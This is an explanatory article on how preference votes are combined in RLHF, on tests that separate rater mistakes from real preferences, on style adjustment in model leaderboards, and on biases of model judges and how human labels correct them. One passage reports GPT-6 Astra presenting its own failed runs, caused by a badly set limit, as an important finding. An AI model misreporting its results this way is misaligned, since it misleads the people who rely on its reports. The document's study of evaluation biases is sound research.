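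Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the time against each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A, although most raters prefer A to B. In the ideal case with $\lambda = 0.1$, RLHF would multiply the odds of B over A by about 21.

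Other methods give different results with the same votes:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Ranks responses by average win rate | B |
| Majority label for each pair | Counts how many opponents a response beats | A |
| Nash learning | Finds a model that no other model would beat in a majority vote | A |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Does the best it can for the least satisfied group | B two-thirds of the time and A one-third, if each lower place costs the same |
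| Population-proportional alignment | Gives groups influence in proportion to their size | A 60% of the time and B 40% |
| Personalisation | Gives each group its own favourite | A for the majority, B for the minority |

Developers commonly take a majority vote on each pair before training and often treat this as a way to remove noise, but in this example it changes the winner. Nash learning corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), and can choose between responses at random when no response beats all the others. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes the population-proportional approach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that some links between these training methods and voting theory are not yet settled practice.

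B may well be the best choice in the example, because nobody ranks it last and the majority might prefer A only slightly while the minority dislikes A intensely. Comparisons alone do not record how strongly people feel. Borda scores tend to favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, which helps to avoid offence but can produce bland answers. Some researchers defend the standard method. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a paper by Oko and colleagues whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

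A more serious problem is that Borda scores depend on which other responses are among the candidates. If the language model had also generated three paraphrases of B, and raters had no preference among the four versions, each version's average win rate would fall to 58%. A would stay at 60% and move into first place, although no rater had changed their mind. Language models often generate several versions of the same answer, so developers could change the ranking this way without noticing.

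None of these rules checks whether a vote reflects what the rater wants. If raters choose a response because its mistake is well hidden, a fairer voting rule will not correct their votes. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test the votes before choosing how to combine them.

### Tests that help to separate the cases

Developers can test disputed judgements in several ways, each of which has a weakness:

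| Test | What suggests a mistake or no opinion | What suggests a preference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item on another day | The rater's choice changes without a pattern | The choice stays the same | A steady bias also repeats |
| Reword the question or swap the order | The choice follows the wording or position | The choice stays the same | New wording may change the meaning |
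| Supply missing information | The rater changes the choice | The rater keeps it | One-sided information can mislead |
| Ask the rater to reconsider | The rater calls the choice a mistake | The rater defends it | The answer may depend on how someone asks |
| Use items with known answers | The rater errs when the same feature is present | The feature causes no errors | The result may not carry over to open-ended work |

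Having raters repeat some items is a cheap first step. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats for each rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. If a rater makes the same choice 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a rater who answers randomly, but not to rank ordinary raters. Spreading the repeats over several days helps to separate a rater's lasting preferences from a temporary state.

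Asking raters the same question again does not reveal that they understand it differently from one another. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will repeat their earlier ratings, and they may have the same values. Asking separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and kind would show whether they disagree about the answer or only about what "helpful" means.

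Developers can give raters more information about the responses and see whether they still make the same choice. For example, two people might prefer a travel plan with an incorrect train time until the developers point out the error. One then switches to the other plan, so their original vote was a mistake by their own standard. The second person still prefers the plan with the error because they only wanted ideas for places to visit, so their vote probably wasn't a mistake.

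Raters change their answers for no particular reason, so developers who tell raters about an error and ask them to choose again need a comparison group that chooses again without being told. If 40% switch after learning about the error and 30% switch without being told, the information accounts for only about 10 percentage points. Developers should look for relevant errors in both responses, whichever one the rater chose. If they point out only the faults of long answers, a preference for length will look like a mistake even when it is legitimate.

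Asking raters to reflect can reveal leanings they do not endorse. Someone who learns that they chose the more flattering answer in 80 of 100 comparisons may be embarrassed, or may say they wanted encouragement. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one side. The order of questions can also alter how people describe their values. Developers should therefore present arguments for both choices, in random order, and check whether the new answer lasts.

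Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies to these tests, because each one relies on a normative assumption. When we supply information, we assume that an informed choice is closer to what a person wants, and when we ask for reflection, we assume the same about a considered choice. Most people would accept both assumptions, which are easier to defend than the assumption that the majority is right.

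Suppose a rater prefers a warm reply to a blunt one on several different days, knows that the warm reply leaves out a medical warning, and still prefers it after hearing the case for including the warning. By these tests, the preference is real. Developers may still decide that the model should give the warning because users could be harmed without it. They would then be overruling the rater and should not describe the change as removing bias.

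## Human raters and model judges in evaluation

Biased votes can also mislead developers who are comparing finished models. If voters like long, neatly formatted answers, a model that writes them will rank higher, whether or not its answers are more useful.

### From votes to a leaderboard

The public site Arena estimates a single strength, $\beta$, for each model by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. This accounts for some models having faced stronger opponents than others. In February 2026, Arena released its ranking code as an open-source package.

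In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms for style. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big),$$

where each $z$ measures how the two answers differ in one respect: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on votes, and the fit estimates it along with the strengths. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the answers' lengths in tokens, the length term starts from

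$$z_1 = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}.$$

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens then differ by 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33.

Suppose B's answers are usually twice as long as A's, and B wins 55% of their comparisons. Without the style terms, B leads by 0.2. If the fit across all models gives length a coefficient of 1.2, B's extra length is worth $1.2 \times 0.33$, or 0.4. Adjusting for length therefore puts A ahead by 0.2.

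Controlling for style also changed some real rankings. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of any style feature. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the changes show that style can reorder a leaderboard, but not how much it affects today's rankings.

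Arena has continued to add terms to its fit. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favour the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Since May the fit has included a term for each bias. The company bias may arise because voters have grown used to the earlier model's style, or because a related model continues the conversation more smoothly. In the second case the adjustment removes a real advantage, though one that would not help the model in a new conversation.

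Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another public leaderboard, which adjusted for length, formatting and loading time in September 2025. Daily users of a model may reasonably care about loading time, even though it is unrelated to an answer's content.

### Whether style is part of quality

Raters' votes cannot determine the size of a shared preference for longer answers if each answer is allowed its own quality. Arena's fit estimates this preference by assigning one strength to each model rather than a separate quality to each answer. If a model wins more often when its answer happens to be longer, the fit attributes the extra wins to length.

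This adjustment for length is correct only if a model's longer answers are otherwise no better than its shorter ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false. For example, an answer to a reasoning question that works through the steps will be longer and may also be more likely to be right. The style terms would then absorb some real quality, and a model that often shows its working would rank too low. Li and colleagues wanted to run randomised trials to separate the effect of style from that of quality.

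Whether to remove style's effect from a ranking depends on how the ranking will be used, even if the effect is estimated perfectly. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a reader who prefers them is not making a mistake. The unadjusted ranking estimates which model people would choose with its default style, while the adjusted ranking estimates which they would choose if both answers had the same length and formatting. A company that plans to give its assistant strict formatting instructions may find the adjusted ranking more useful, because style is usually easier to change than accuracy. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use may be better served by the unadjusted ranking.

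### Constant errors in model judges

Developers use model judges to assess far more responses than they could pay people to read. Since October 2026, Arena has used one in its rankings of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. The judge decides whether a failed command was the agent's mistake. It replaced fixed rules that counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures.

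A model judge does not get tired, and developers can have it compare the same two responses in both orders. If it chooses whichever response comes first both times, they know that position decided the result and can count the pair as a tie. This test is harder to run on people, who, unlike the model, may remember the pair.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured the preferences of four reward models and three model judges for length and style, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by making it longer, and then rewrite the result to reduce it again. They compared the two rewrites so that both would contain any side effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

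The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while the human majority chose it 33.7% of the time. The reward models chose versions with added jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. The model judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The exception was numbered or bulleted lists, which people liked about as much as the reward models did.

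Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This figure probably overstates their errors, because the people often disagreed with each other. On the length pairs, the reported agreement implies that the votes were unanimous only about 16% of the time. If every person had a 60% chance of choosing the shorter answer, two separate panels of three would disagree on 46% of pairs by chance. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is stronger evidence of bias, since random choices by people would pull their figure towards 50% and narrow the gap. The human judgments on the fifth feature, vagueness, have a different weakness, because the researchers made them themselves and knew what they were testing.

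A judge can match people's overall rate and still be inaccurate. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the majority's on 40.6% of those pairs.

The reward models may have learned some of these preferences from human votes. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from their training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with expertise. The rewritten answers added the terms without adding expertise. People mostly rejected these answers, but the reward models chose them almost half the time. Li and colleagues feared the same problem with length, where a feature that accompanies quality is mistaken for it.

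Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had been given an exaggerated feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement about length fell by only 3.4 points, and disagreement about structure and flattery rose by about 4 points each. These three changes could all be due to chance.

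### Preference for their own output

A model judge that favours its own answers is not necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. Suppose the judge chooses its own answers over a rival's 70% of the time, and people who cannot see which model wrote each answer choose them 60% of the time. The judge's excess is the 10 points above the human rate, not the 20 points above an even split.

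Poor judgement can also look like self-preference. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may miss the mistake when it judges its own answer, but it might also miss the same mistake in another model's work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allows for this by using other models of matched ability as a baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the apparent self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B, a large model, from 54.1% to 20.0%, and eliminated it for five of the 11 models tested. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though, seven of the 11 still favoured themselves by more than chance could explain.

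Some model judges are biased against their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured 20 models on a scale where zero means no bias. Eight favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it, and three were too close to zero to tell. Scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers therefore cannot apply the same correction for self-preference to every judge. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that more capable models were not less biased and could be more so.

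The result also depends on the task and the method. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, every model favoured its own output. In most cases the size of the bias changed significantly when the judge was also given a reference answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores reducing self-preference on open-ended tasks by changing the style of the responses or the data used in the later stages of training.

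A model could also overrate its own work because it judges by the same habits that produced it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, grades models on tasks from its own work by the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round, describes a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that was cluttered with information, while a human designer made a simple one. If a model adds detail because it associates detail with quality, it might also prefer the cluttered chart as a judge. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding. A judge prone to the same error might accept that conclusion.

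Human raters sometimes share a model judge's preference for AI-written work. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Eric Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared reviews of unpublished research papers by AI models and by well-paid experts. A model judge preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors who did not know which reviews were by AI. Without the editors' ratings, readers could easily have mistaken the model judge's preference for bias.

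### Many copies of one judge

Model judges are cheap to run, so developers may ask the same one to assess each pair many times and take the average. This reduces the judge's variable error, which comes from randomness in how a language model chooses its words. It does not reduce the constant error, because the judge has the same training and the same biases each time. If the judge is biased toward long answers, the average will be too, just as averaging one astronomer's repeated timings of a star does not remove that astronomer's constant error.

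Errors on particular items also repeat. If a judge misreads an ambiguous answer once, it will probably misread it again. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.8, then by the formula for correlated judges, any number of runs is worth at most $1/0.8 = 1.25$ independent judges. If developers switch off the randomness, the runs are normally identical and extra runs add nothing.

Using several models helps only as far as their errors differ. In the test of image judges, four models built on Qwen favoured one another in nine of the 12 possible pairings. Choosing models from different companies avoids that problem, but the three judges that favoured flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A panel of all three would therefore still have had much of that bias.

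### Correcting a judge with human labels

Developers can measure a judge's errors by having people assess a small sample of the same comparisons. Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 10,000 prompts and favours A in 62% of cases. People also compare the systems on 200 more prompts, chosen at random from the same source, and the judge assesses those too:

| | People prefer A | People prefer B |
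|---|---|---|
| Judge favours A | 108 | 16 |
| Judge favours B | 12 | 64 |
| Share in which the judge favours A | 90% | 20% |

If people would prefer A in a fraction $\pi$ of all cases, the judge should favour A in a fraction $0.90\pi + 0.20(1-\pi)$. Setting this equal to 0.62 gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.62 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.60.$$

This is the same correction as for a rater tested on known-answer items, with people's preferences in place of the answer key.

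The judge was only two points off because its errors in the two directions almost cancelled. Suppose the judge has the same error rates when it compares two other systems, and people prefer the first system in 30% of cases. The judge will favour that system in $0.90 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.70$, or 41%, of cases, which is 11 points too high. If developers subtracted two points from all of this judge's results, this one would still be nine points too high.

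The correction makes the result less precise. The two error rates come from only 120 and 80 comparisons, and dividing by 0.70 magnifies their uncertainty. The corrected result has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is no better than using the 200 human preferences alone. Error rates are more useful when developers measure them on a larger sample and apply them to systems that people have not compared. That works only if the rates stay the same, and they may not. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers after training had made the answers more persuasive, and a model judge's rates could change in the same way.

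Prediction-powered inference is a more general method, which combines many machine predictions with a few human labels. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge favours A on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be the same for people. With $N$ prompts that only the judge assessed and $n$ that people assessed too, the estimate is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - J_i).$$

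The first part is the judge's result and the second is its average error on the human sample. In the example, people preferred A in 60% of the sample and the judge favoured it in 62%, so the estimate is $0.62 - 0.02 = 0.60$. With a random sample of prompts, the judge's bias cancels on average, however large it is. The formula also works for ratings and other numerical scores.

An inaccurate judge makes the second part noisy, so a refined version multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight in both parts. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.7. The methods compare as follows:

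| Method | Estimate | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 prompts | 62% | 0.5 |
| People alone, 200 prompts | 60% | 3.5 |
| Correction by error rates | 60% | 3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 2.7 |
| The same with the best weight | 60% | 2.5 |

The judge alone has the smallest standard error because that figure leaves out its constant error. With the best weight, the 200 human labels are worth about 390. When the judge has assessed many more prompts than people have, the gain depends almost entirely on the correlation $r$ between the judge's verdicts and people's, and $n$ labels are worth about

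$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}.$$

In the example, $r$ is about 0.71.

On some difficult judgements, current model judges add little to human labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If the model and the researchers each choose either side equally often, 60% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, so 200 human labels combined with the model's judgements would be about as informative as 208 human labels alone. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77% of pairs, which by the same calculation would raise the 208 to about 280. With only 92 pairs, the model's agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so its judgements could be somewhat more useful to developers than this or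 almost useless.

Developers could also treat a model judge as another rater in a many-facet Rasch model and estimate its severity separately for answers it generated itself, in case it is lenient only towards those.

### When the human sample is biased

All of these methods correct the judge to match the human raters in the sample, so they replace the judge's constant error with any constant error the raters share. Suppose ordinary raters prefer A in 60% of cases, partly because it sounds confident, while experts who check the facts would prefer it in 50%. Prediction-powered inference will give about 60%, even if the number of human labels rises from 200 to 20,000 and the standard error falls below half a point.

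Shared biases can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. For example, one answer in each pair might be just a padded version of the other. If people choose the padded answer 80% of the time and the judge independently does the same, they will agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of the pairs, although the padding added nothing of value. This is a particular risk with judges that learned from human preferences.

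The choice of items also affects a judge's measured error rate. For *TASTE*, researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that the researchers said they held strongly. Both steps made the labels more consistent. But a discussion can spread one person's mistake to the whole group, and a judge's error rate on clear cases may not apply to close ones. If a judge errs on 10% of clear pairs and 40% of close ones, and half of all pairs are close, its overall error rate is 25%, but a sample of only clear pairs would give an estimate of 10%.

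Where answers have checkable parts, developers can check both the model judge and the human raters against an answer key. For the rest, they can ask experts to spend longer rating a random part of the human sample, then use the same formula with the ordinary raters in the judge's place. The experts then become the standard, but they may have biases too. For example, the journal editors and the model judge who preferred AI-written reviews might both have been responding to thoroughness and polish. Researchers could look for outside evidence by counting the real errors each review helped the papers' authors correct.
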